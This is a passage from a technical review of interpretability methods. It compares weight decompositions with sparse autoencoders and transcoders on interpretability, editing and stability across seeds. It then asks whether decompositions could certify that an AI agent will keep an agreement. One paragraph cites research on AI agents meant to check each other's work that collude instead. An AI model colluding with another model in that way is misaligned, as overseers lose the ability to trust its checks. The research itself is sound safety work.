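| | Gemma-2-2B | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

On the two larger models, VPD's subcomponents were close to uninterpretable by this test. The local loss helped only a little, and on Qwen it made the overlap worse. ASPD clearly beat the transcoder on Gemma, beat it by a smaller margin on GPT-2 small, and roughly matched it on Qwen.

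### Editing the weights

For the editing test, the researchers chose one or more latents of the separate SAE as targets, picked the subcomponents with the largest estimated effect on them, and subtracted these from the weights. They then measured what share of the total change in the SAE's latents fell on the targets. The table shows how many times larger this share was than after removing random subcomponents, with the share itself in brackets:

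| Targets | Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD | VPD with local loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | GPT-2 small | 3.1 (4.0%) | 3.0 (4.9%) | 0.9 (1.7%) | 0.3 (0.7%) |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 (1.3%) | 4.3 (1.2%) | 0.5 (0.4%) | 0.7 (0.6%) |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 (5.3%) | 2.5 (5.0%) | 0.9 (2.0%) | 1.1 (2.1%) |
| 1 to 50 | GPT-2 small | 2.8 (2.2%) | 2.4 (2.7%) | 0.9 (1.5%) | 0.1 (0.2%) |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 1.8 (0.8%) | 4.0 (0.8%) | 0.4 (0.4%) | 0.5 (0.4%) |
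| | Qwen-3-8B | 11.1 (4.4%) | 2.0 (3.9%) | 0.8 (1.7%) | 0.9 (1.5%) |

VPD's chosen subcomponents were mostly no better than random ones. On Qwen, ASPD's edits were only slightly better targeted than the transcoder's. ASPD's ratios were larger mainly because its random edits hit the targets less often.

Even with the best edits, about 95% of the change fell on latents other than the targets, though the targets still received far more than they would if the change were spread evenly over tens of thousands of latents. The test also includes only tokens on which a target latent was active, so it would miss any damage on other tokens. Edits could cause such damage because subtracting a subcomponent from the weights changes the matrix on every token, including those where ASPD had switched that subcomponent off.

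### The indirect-object circuit

ASPD's developers also jointly split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 subcomponents. They used the result to study the well-known circuit that lets the model predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier research had worked out which attention heads produce this answer, and the developers used ASPD to describe which weights those heads use.

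In one head, a subcomponent detects repeated names. In another, a query subcomponent for names works with a key subcomponent for tokens that follow a name, so the second "John" attends to the word after the first "John". Both heads feed a third, which attends from the final "to" to the second "John" and steers later heads away from that name. Removing one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent from the third head's weights largely suppressed its attention to the second "John".

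The researchers started from the known circuit, so they knew which heads to examine and what to look for. In the head they studied that copies the answer, they found a subcomponent for women that raises the probability of female names and lowers that of male ones, but no subcomponent specific to "Mary". This explains why the model chooses "Mary" over "John", but would not explain how it chooses between two women's names. They also found many subcomponents for tokens that follow a name, but only a few of these mattered. They suggest that feature splitting may be the cause.

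### Whether VPD had a fair test

The comparison doesn't show whether VPD fails on larger models or just had the wrong settings. ASPD's developers gave VPD the same loss weights on all three models, although its importance penalty needs tuning for each network. They set the penalty's weight to 0.00001, a twentieth of the value Bushnaq and colleagues used. A lower weight may suit a single matrix, but it could also make the penalty too weak.

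ASPD's developers noticed that VPD's subcomponents were too dense and tried adjusting the penalty during training to reach the intended sparsity, but VPD still did poorly on Gemma and Qwen. They also repeated the intruder test counting only importances above 0.1, as VPD's developers recommend. This raised VPD's score on GPT-2 small from 0.37 to 0.53, about level with the transcoder. Its scores on Gemma and Qwen rose only to 0.22 and 0.26.

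Splitting a single matrix may put VPD at a disadvantage. When every other matrix stays intact, removing parts of one may hardly change the model's output, so VPD's main loss provides little training signal. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, had similar trouble when they split single MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5 models. VPD with its original loss did not preserve the models' predictions well enough for their comparison, so they replaced that loss with a local one. This makes a mistake by one group a less likely explanation for the trouble. But both comparisons used VPD to split one matrix at a time, whereas its developers had split all of a model's matrices together.

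The ASPD paper does not report how accurately each decomposition reproduces the model's output, so it is hard to tell whether the VPD runs had trained properly. VPD's developers do not appear to have replied. The VPD paper describes scaling as unfinished work that may need a better search for harmful masks and better importance predictions.

### What ASPD gives up

ASPD leaves out both the ablation losses and the requirement that the parts sum to the weights. Its developers justify this with experiments on the other methods. Adding a random-ablation loss to the transcoder lowered its intruder score from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 small, from 0.29 to 0.24 on Gemma and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen. Penalising any difference between the sum of the parts and the weights did less harm on GPT-2 small (0.45) and Qwen (0.36), and about the same on Gemma (0.24).

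These results may reflect the properties of transcoders more than those of ablation. In the one-dimensional example, an input of 3 leaves the second latent off. The ablation loss sometimes switches it on, which changes the output to 6, so the loss penalises the arrangement that lets the transcoder work.

Removing the ablation losses from VPD with the local loss lowered the intruder score from 0.43 to 0.28 on GPT-2 small, but raised it from 0.25 to 0.30 on Gemma and from 0.24 to 0.27 on Qwen. Editing got worse on all three models. With one target, the share of the change that fell on it dropped to 0.2% or less. ASPD's developers still think ablation losses could make parts easier to edit independently and prevent feature splitting, but leave adding them to ASPD for later work.

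Without these losses, ASPD has little protection against the false splits that VPD's strict condition rules out. Matching each matrix's output limits the reconstruction error, but ASPD can still describe one linear map with many narrow subcomponents. For attention output matrices, such as the one in Qwen, the encoder also reads the residual stream after the attention layer has written to it, so it can choose subcomponents using the output they have to reproduce. VPD's importance predictor also has access to later activations, but masking limits what it can gain from them. ASPD's results are good evidence that it finds readable units at this scale, but much weaker evidence that those units are the model's own mechanisms.

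Other methods can work more directly with the weights of large models. Yan and colleagues approximate a matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. This product is a sum of rank-one pieces that each read and write only a few coordinates. The pieces are always active, so no predictor has to choose among them. On single matrices, the method matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1% of their training data, and they also applied it to a matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters. But when they replaced all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once, errors built up, and they had to retrain the nonzero values on the model's output.

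The ASPD paper does not report whether a second run with a different seed finds the same subcomponents. ASPD's encoder resembles a TopK SAE's, so the method may well have the same instability.

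## Whether the same units return across seeds and dictionary sizes

For VPD, unlike ASPD, there is a direct test of whether a second run finds the same units. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD on their four-layer language model with different seeds and measured how closely the units matched, using mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). They did the same for per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, under both end-to-end and local training:

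| Units compared | MMCS between seeds |
|---|---|
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| Per-layer transcoders, end-to-end training | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, end-to-end training | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders, local training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, local training | 0.61 |
| VPD, whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, grouped components | 0.32 |
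| Untrained VPD, write directions | 0.13 |
| Untrained VPD, read directions | 0.13 |
| Untrained VPD, whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.01 |

The untrained scores measure chance agreement. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, but VPD has about 1,600 subcomponents per matrix, and the best match among that many random directions is about 0.12. VPD's trained directions agree much better than that. Still, two directions with a similarity of 0.5 are 60° apart, which is far from identical.

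The fairest comparison is between VPD's read or write directions and the latents of end-to-end transcoders, because all of these are single directions found by methods trained on the model's final output. VPD scores slightly higher, although the transcoders cover only the MLPs, while VPD also splits the attention matrices. Locally trained transcoders are a less direct comparison because they differ from VPD in training target as well as in the kind of unit.

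### Why whole subcomponents score lower

The score of 0.28 for whole subcomponents looks much worse than the others, but most of the gap comes from arithmetic. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their parts:

cos(uvᵀ, u′v′ᵀ) = cos(u, u′) · cos(v, v′)

The similarity between two subcomponents' matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions, so if both directions have a similarity of 0.7, the matrices have a similarity of only 0.49. VPD's averages of 0.48 and 0.52 for the two directions multiply to about 0.25, so its matrix similarity of 0.28 is close to what one would expect. This figure should not be compared with the 0.44 for transcoders, which is a score for single directions.

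The rank-one score suggests that either many matches are only partial, or a subcomponent's read and write directions resemble those of two different subcomponents in the other run. If some subcomponents recurred exactly and the rest matched no better than chance, between 41% and 44% would have to recur to produce the averages for single directions. If the same subcomponents accounted for both averages, the rank-one score would be about 0.4, but the actual score is well below that.

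Paulo and Belrose counted an SAE latent as shared only if its read and write directions both reached a similarity of 0.7, and 42% of latents met this threshold. VPD's subcomponents have an average rank-one similarity of 0.28, so at most 58% of them could pass that test. The true share is probably much lower, because this limit assumes that all the others have a similarity of zero. The averages therefore don't show whether VPD's units recur more or less often than the SAE latents did.

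The grouped components agreed only slightly better, at 0.32, even though grouping should remove any disagreement that comes only from splitting the same mechanism along different directions. Perhaps little of the disagreement comes from such splits, or the grouping algorithm's random choices add more.

### The effect of the training target

The training target seems to matter much more than whether a method decomposes weights or activations. When training targets the final output instead of each layer's own output, the score falls from 0.81 to 0.44 for per-layer transcoders and from 0.61 to 0.35 for cross-layer transcoders. When both are trained end-to-end, VPD and per-layer transcoders have scores within 0.1 of each other.

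Braun and colleagues compared each latent in their GPT-2 SAEs with its nearest match in an SAE of the same type trained with another seed. Locally trained SAEs learned similar latents in both runs, while purely end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones. The number of latents in use doesn't explain the difference, because smaller dictionaries usually agree better across seeds and the purely end-to-end SAE used fewer latents than the local one.

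The third type of SAE was also trained to match the final output, but its loss included the activations of later layers. Its latents were similar across seeds. Output matching therefore seems to lower agreement across seeds mainly when nothing else constrains how the network reaches the output.

For all three types of SAE, two seeds gave similar rises in loss and similar numbers of active latents, so the disagreement between purely end-to-end SAEs doesn't mean that some runs failed. Because quite different dictionaries can score equally well, similar training scores are no evidence of similar latents. In these experiments the seed also determined the training text, whereas Paulo and Belrose varied only the starting weights.

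For example, the output does not fix the length of the activation vectors. At layer 6, the purely end-to-end SAE produced vectors that averaged only 31% of the originals' length, excluding the first token. The local SAE's vectors were 92% as long. The shorter vectors do little harm because the network rescales its activations before using them. Length has no effect on cosine similarity, but a loss that permits such a large change in length may also allow many different choices of direction.

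Local training removes much of this freedom, but some of the agreement it produces may concern details that the network hardly uses. At layer 10, Braun and colleagues found a cluster containing 593 latents from the local SAE and only two from the SAE with the later-layer terms. The latents in this cluster point away from the direction in which the activations vary most. That direction mainly marks the first token of a text. At other tokens, the SAE with the later-layer terms reproduced the direction poorly, and the researchers describe the direction as having low functional importance. Two local SAEs could therefore agree on hundreds of latents that matter little to the network's output.

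A local loss might not help VPD as much. VPD already reconstructs hidden activations fairly well without being trained to do so. Bushnaq and colleagues report an error of 0.41, compared with 0.33 when they trained on those activations directly. They normally leave this loss out so that VPD doesn't have to reproduce noise from superposition. Comparing seeds with and without the loss would show whether output matching causes VPD's low agreement.

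### What happens when the dictionary grows

A method should also find the same units when it has more capacity than it needs. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the 38,912 subcomponents of their main decomposition. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens, and sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same. The researchers saw the same pattern for VPD or SPD in toy networks and in a smaller language model trained on simple stories. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all of their latents whether the dictionary had 4,000 or 32,000.

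These counts are hard to reconcile with the 9,972 subcomponents in use in the main decomposition, which had the same capacity as one of the four runs. The main count required an average causal importance above one in a million. A subcomponent can exceed that only if it is active on more than one token in a million, so the main count should have been lower than that run's. The test runs may have used different settings, or a higher threshold for calling a subcomponent active. Neither would affect the comparison among the four runs.

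Even if the number of units stays constant, the units themselves could differ between runs. To look for feature splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues compared write directions between small and large runs, counting any similarity above 0.5 as a match. If a unit in the small run has several matches in the large run, the large run has probably split it. When per-layer transcoders grew from 4,000 to 32,000 latents, 57.0% of the small run's latents had several matches. When VPD's capacity grew by the same factor, from half to four times the original, only 2.7% of subcomponents did.

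The 2.7% figure is weaker evidence than it appears because a subcomponent with no match counts as unsplit, and VPD's subcomponents match poorly between runs. Between seeds, the average similarity to the nearest write direction is 0.48, just under the threshold. Bushnaq and colleagues note that similarity was also low between runs of different sizes.

A better measure would be the share of *matched* subcomponents that have several matches. If 40% of subcomponents have at least one match, the 2.7% with several matches are about 7% of the matched ones. If only 5% have a match, the share is 54%, about as high as for the transcoders. The second case seems less likely, because Bushnaq and colleagues found similar results with thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, and many more subcomponents should have a match at 0.3. The test also partly repeats the first result, since a larger transcoder has about eight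 times as many latents to match with, while a larger VPD run has no more subcomponents than a small one.

The constant count is therefore the better evidence that VPD does not keep splitting its units. It fits the theoretical argument that random and adversarial masks penalise false splits. But neither the count nor the matching test shows that a larger run recovers the units of a smaller one.

### What changes between runs of an SAE

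The most detailed evidence on which units fail to return comes from SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, changing only the starting weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose write direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, about 75% of them did.

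They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The shares depend on the type of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK (main experiment) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
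| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. The most stable type, ReLU with an L1 penalty, reconstructs the activations worst, but greater stability doesn't always mean worse reconstruction. JumpReLU explains as much variance as the last TopK version with a third as many unstable latents, though it needs more active latents to do so. In the main experiment, longer training reduced the share of unstable latents until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

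Unstable latents mostly respond to rare details of spelling or formatting. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions, even though the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. They chose this ratio to make the comparison fair, because unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%.

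An unstable latent may be one of several ways to describe something that every run finds. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were unrelated, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The SAEs found largely the same plane but different directions within it.

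GPT-2 shows signs of the same effect. The unstable latents of one run have an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The main directions of the unstable latents in one run also capture the unstable latents of other runs well. Some overlap would occur by chance, because a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains, on average, 60% of the squared length of any vector. The overlap is more informative for the few strongest directions, where chance would produce little of it. The researchers do not claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

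If this explanation is right, an inspector could sometimes make a reproducible claim about a group of latents even though no single latent recurs. The inspector would have to describe the whole space, for example by measuring the effect of removing everything in it from the model. The same might be true of VPD, but either its grouped components would have to agree much better than they do now, or the shared spaces would have to be larger than the groups.

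### Attempts to make SAEs more consistent

Some researchers think ordinary SAEs are already fairly consistent. Song and colleagues report an average similarity of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations, using one-to-one matching. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose report. For example, if 60% of latents had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest had 0.53, the average would be 0.80, but 40% would still have no good match.

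Several groups have tried to raise agreement by changing how SAEs are trained, but some of the reported gains depend on how the runs were initialised. Archetypal SAEs require every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of points taken from the data. Their developers reported much better stability, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that both seeds started from the same cluster centres. Based on control experiments that remove the constraint or start an ordinary TopK SAE from the same centres, the paper attributes most of the final agreement to the shared start. Another method trains two SAEs side by side and penalises differences between them. This may produce useful dictionaries, but agreement between those two SAEs is then not evidence that their latents are real.

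A different approach removes some of the freedom in the SAE itself. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, noticed that many latents have read and write directions that are nearly perpendicular. Such latents tended to have poorer matches in other SAEs. Their method forces the dot product of the two directions to be exactly 1, by computing the read direction w from the write direction d and a freely trained vector z:

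w = z + ((1 − z·d) / ‖d‖²) d

For instance, with d = (1, 0) and z = (0.4, 0.3), w is (1, 0.3). On Gemma 2 2B, this choice of w raised the MMCS between seeds from early in training. It also nearly eliminated latents that never activate, which could account for part of the gain, because inactive latents may keep almost random directions and lower the average.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. On a small Pythia model, the share of latents that recurred by Paulo and Belrose's strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%, and the average best similarity rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7. But in the version they studied most closely, the penalty also shrank the working dictionary from 16,384 latents to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose less sharply, from fewer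 than 330 to about 600. They suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar latents, but they did not train one.

Adding a latent's write direction to the model's activations also changed the generated text as intended more often with the penalty (13.0% of attempts) than without it (6.3%). These figures cover only latents that a language model could describe, which were all 300 sampled without the penalty but only 185 of the 300 sampled with it.

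Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with the latents in a fixed order, so that the first few give a good reconstruction and each further one improves it. On artificial data, this raised agreement between seeds from 0.57 to 0.66. On Gemma 2 2B, the earliest latents agreed better across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs, which order only a few large groups of latents. However, average agreement over the whole dictionary was lower than for the Matryoshka SAEs.

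Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents of SAEs from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. However, that training made some of its latents less likely to recur, which suggests that the less stable directions are useful for reconstruction. The method also needs several complete training runs to produce one dictionary.

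Even when two dictionaries are similar, they may describe the same text differently. Nelson and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement on Pythia 160M, with 40 active latents per token:

| Version | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative activations | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.797 | 0.375 |

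The overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one. An overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 latents active in one run have counterparts that are active in the other. Allowing negative activations raises this to about 31. MMCS measures only the similarity of directions, so VPD's scores don't show whether matching subcomponents would be important for a particular input in both runs.

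### How much weight agreement deserves

Bushnaq and colleagues, who value mechanistic faithfulness more than agreement between seeds, are unsure how much these scores matter. The transcoder results give their doubt some support. Locally trained transcoders agreed best across seeds but preserved the model's predictions less well than VPD did at similar sparsity, although the comparison favoured VPD.

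Experiments on artificial data also show that SAEs from different runs can match one another better than they match the true directions. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, ordinary SAEs had an average similarity of 0.57 to one another but only 0.48 to the true directions, so different runs made some of the same mistakes. The ordered SAEs were closer to the true directions (0.81) than to one another (0.66). Song and colleagues found a closer link in their own artificial data, where agreement between runs and agreement with the true directions rose together and ended at similar values. However, their SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were true directions, which nobody can arrange for a real language model.

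Agreement across seeds can still reveal problems that other tests miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Some of these SAEs scored highly on automatic interpretability tests, but very few of their latents recurred across seeds. A researcher who looked only at the descriptions could have mistaken these latents for real features of a trained model.

For VPD, the argument from faithfulness would be stronger if the runs that disagree were all faithful. The published decomposition fails under a long search for harmful masks, so seeds might differ because training stopped at different imperfect solutions. Running the same search on every seed would help test this explanation. Researchers could also choose a change to the original weights and use each decomposition to predict its effect. Faithful decompositions should give nearly the same prediction, even if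 they divide the weights differently.

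## What a decomposition can certify about future choices

Suppose two companies deal with each other through AI agents. Before relying on the other's agent, one company inspects that agent's weights to find out whether it will keep an agreement. An accurate account of the agent's past behaviour is not enough, because the agreement may come under strain in a situation the agent has not faced before.

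### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied an idealised version of this problem since 2004, when the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) counts software, company bylaws and model weights as programs in this sense.

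The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so ordinary game theory predicts that both will defect. Programs that can read each other's code can do better. CliqueBot cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies earn 2 points each, and a player who submits any other program against CliqueBot earns at most 1.

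*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to destroy this equilibrium and make the programs defect. A sturdier program, DupocBot, searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each has to prove that the other's search will succeed, which seems circular.

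*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) shows that intuition is a poor guide to whether programs that can read each other's full code will cooperate. Some that one would expect to defect against each other cooperate, and others do the reverse. Even with the code in hand, someone still has to derive what a program will choose. For a neural network, a good decomposition might make that derivation short enough to carry out.

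Certificates could also do harm. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in agents that are supposed to check each other's work but collude instead. Cooperation is the bad outcome in that setting, and in their simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it increased as the programs learned more about each other.

### What a certificate needs

A *certificate* is a checkable argument that a network's behaviour stays within stated bounds on every input of a stated set. An example would be "on every input in the set X, the agent breaks the agreement with a probability of at most 0.01". To get there from a decomposition, an inspector needs:

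- a stated set of inputs, precise enough that anyone can tell whether an input belongs to it
- a bound that holds on the whole set, not just on average or on a sample
- a bounded remainder, meaning a limit on the effect of everything the chosen units leave out
- a link from the units to the choice.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the first three into one condition:

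‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

Here f is the network, f_C is a circuit taken from it with the other parts held at fixed values, and Z contains every input within some distance of a few examples. To prove the condition, the method joins the network and the circuit into one larger network and applies a *verifier*, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs. The tests used image classifiers of a kind common in verification research. Circuits chosen by sampling could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the image.

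To determine what the agent will choose, the inspector compares the smallest gap between the chosen units' scores for "keep" and "break" with the most the remainder can change that gap. Suppose the chosen units score "keep" above "break" by at least 0.8 on every input in X, and the remainder can change this gap by at most 0.3. The agent then prefers "keep" on every input in X. If the limit on the remainder is 1.1 instead, the inspector can't conclude anything about the choice, even if the agent would keep the agreement every time.

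### How the different units measure up

Local dictionaries, end-to-end dictionaries and weight components each meet some of these needs:

| | Local dictionaries | End-to-end dictionaries | Weight components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated set of inputs | Activations near a given text | Sampled text only | Sampled text only |
| Bound on the whole set | For single layers | Not yet | Not yet |
| Bounded remainder | At the layer itself | Not yet | Exact in the weights, but its effect on the output has no bound |
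| Link to the choice | Through all later layers | Direct comparison of outputs | Direct comparison of outputs |

Local dictionaries have had the most thorough test. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a verifier to compute upper bounds on the error of SAEs and transcoders over sets of activations built from versions of a sentence with synonyms swapped in. They obtained bounds at every layer of GPT-2, but the bounds were larger in later layers. Direct searches for bad cases also found larger errors in later layers, so the increase can't be due only to the verifier. Verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so the sets were local to each layer. Each bound therefore applies to the error of one dictionary at one layer, not to the resulting error in the model's output.

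The latents themselves were sensitive to wording. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 strongest latents before and after a change of wording. In the worst layer of GPT-2, swapping one word for a synonym left roughly 8 of an SAE's 20 strongest latents the same (an overlap of 0.27). Rephrasing the whole sentence left about two. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose prediction changed for 21% of the single-word swaps.

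Ladner and Althoff lowered the proven limit by about 90% by fine-tuning an SAE to keep its error small over whole sets of activations. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 latents were guaranteed to stay active. An inspector who relied on one particular latent would probably have no guarantee that it would stay active.

End-to-end dictionaries, by contrast, have the advantage that their training directly measures the effect on the network's choice. A proof that the network's outputs with and without the dictionary match on every input in the set would be enough for a certificate, even if the dictionary did not follow the network's own computation. This is hard to prove, because agreement on sampled text does not guarantee agreement on the whole set.

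Weight components start with an advantage that neither kind of dictionary has. The subcomponents and the delta component add up to the weights exactly, and the weights are the same for every input. If R is the part of a matrix that an explanation leaves out, its effect on an activation vector a satisfies

‖Ra‖ ≤ s ‖a‖

where s is the largest singular value of R. With s = 0.02 and activations no longer than 30, the omitted part changes the matrix's output by at most 0.6, whatever the text.

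In practice R is unlikely to be that small, because VPD leaves out nearly all of its subcomponents on any given token, and a subcomponent can be inactive without being small. A certificate would have to prove that the omitted subcomponents are inactive on every input in the set, and no published decomposition of a language model includes such a proof.

VPD's adversarial search can't fill this gap, because it gives only a lower bound on the worst error and a certificate needs an upper bound. The large network that predicts which subcomponents matter is another obstacle, because it is not part of the agent and would have to be verified too. An inspector could avoid verifying it by using one fixed list of subcomponents for the whole set of inputs. This list would be longer than the one for any single input, but the inspector could then bound the effect of everything outside it once for the whole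 set.

### Proofs built on an explanation

Researchers have turned explanations into complete proofs for some very small networks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this. The model that VPD decomposed has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and 512 positions, so the number of possible texts has more than 2,400 digits.

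A *compact proof* uses an explanation to avoid most of this work. It combines a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on the weights never returns more than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are, with a record of running that calculation on the particular network. Wherever the explanation does not determine something, the calculation uses the most harmful possibility. Gross and colleagues call this a "pessimal ablation". It is similar to VPD's harmful masks, except that the proof has to cover the true worst case.

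The explanation in this case is simple. The network pays exponentially more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Gross and colleagues used different amounts of this explanation in different proofs:

| Proof | Average proven accuracy | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Use the network's separate paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
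| Full explanation, with a cruder way of adding up terms | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, because the network's structure guarantees that the results for all other inputs follow from these. It takes about one four-millionth of the computation needed to run the network on every input, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The proof based on the full explanation takes even less computation, but that explanation describes the network less exactly, so the worst-case assumptions weaken the bound more.

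Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, measured the same loss in a network that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 59. They found that its MLP approximates an integral, with each neuron acting as one rectangle under a curve. The true error of this description was 3–5%, but the best bound they could prove without trying every input was 48–70%, because errors from neighbouring rectangles partly cancel and they had no efficient way to account for this.

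Such a proof is still valid when the explanation is poor, but it proves less. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The researchers used the explanation to build an idealised network and computed how far its correct answer was ahead of the others. They then calculated an upper limit on the difference between the idealised network and the real one. The real network's answer to an input is proven correct if the lead is larger than this limit, the same comparison as 0.8 against 0.3 in the agreement example.

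They tried two explanations on 100 trained networks. An earlier one, published by other researchers, gave a proven accuracy of 0% for every network. Their own gave 50.4% on average, with at least 95% for 45 of the networks and no useful guarantee for about half. Many of that half turned out to work differently from the explanation. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, but in a compact proof, incomplete understanding leads to a low proven accuracy.

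### Why small errors ruin the bounds

All of these networks have a single layer. In deeper networks, each layer can magnify the error that it receives. If ε_l is the limit on the error after layer l, then

ε_l = K_l ε_{l−1} + t_l

where K_l is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs (its *Lipschitz constant*) and t_l is the new error at that layer. Suppose each of 12 layers adds an error of 0.01. If no layer stretches differences, the total is at most 0.12. If each can double them, the limit is about 41. The real error may be tiny, but the inspector can't prove it this way.

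*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this formula to show how a dictionary could yield a proof automatically. A *crosscoder* is a dictionary that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one set of latents. The same procedure would apply to any network that has a crosscoder. For a small model that writes children's stories, the method gave useful limits within single MLP layers but no useful limit for the whole model.

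Part of the error comes from several latents acting on the same neuron. With a training penalty on this overlap, keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron preserved about 60% of the MLP's performance, up from 10%. Dictionaries can therefore be trained to be easier to prove things about, though the penalty made this one somewhat less accurate. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which certifies attention mechanisms for inputs close to a given one, also finds that its bounds get looser as the dimension grows.

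Better explanations might not remove the problem. Gross and colleagues found that simplifying three matrices separately gave a uselessly loose bound on the error in their product, although the actual error was small. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors fail to build up. If so, even a very capable theorem prover would often find no proof much shorter than checking every input.

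One alternative to worst-case limits is to estimate a network's average output. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) do this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* by tracking the approximate distribution of the network's activations from layer to layer. The method's advantage over sampling grows as the event being estimated gets rarer, which makes it attractive for an agreement that an agent would break only once in a million cases. However, it gives an estimate rather than a guarantee and needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and the main results concern networks with random weights.

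The other option is to change the network. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed the normalisation layers from a model the size of GPT-2 small, replaced some attention heads with short programs and retrained a few remaining weights. The resulting circuit outputs either a single or a double mark to close a quotation. Somani proved that its output is correct on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that small changes to the final activations can't alter which mark it outputs.

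This result comes closer than the others to certifying a language model's choice, but the proof applies to the rebuilt model, not the original, and covers only which of the two marks scores higher. For a similar task with brackets, the circuit matched exactly only when it included all 144 attention heads. Keeping an agreement is much harder to specify than closing a quotation, and there is no obvious finite list of prompts for it.

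### The gap in numbers

VPD's published results allow a rough estimate of how far it is from a useful certificate. *Pinsker's inequality* limits how much the probability of any action a can differ between two distributions p and q:

|p(a) − q(a)| ≤ √(KL/2)

Take p as the original network's prediction and q as the prediction of the simplified account that remains after masking:

| KL divergence | Largest possible change in an action's probability |
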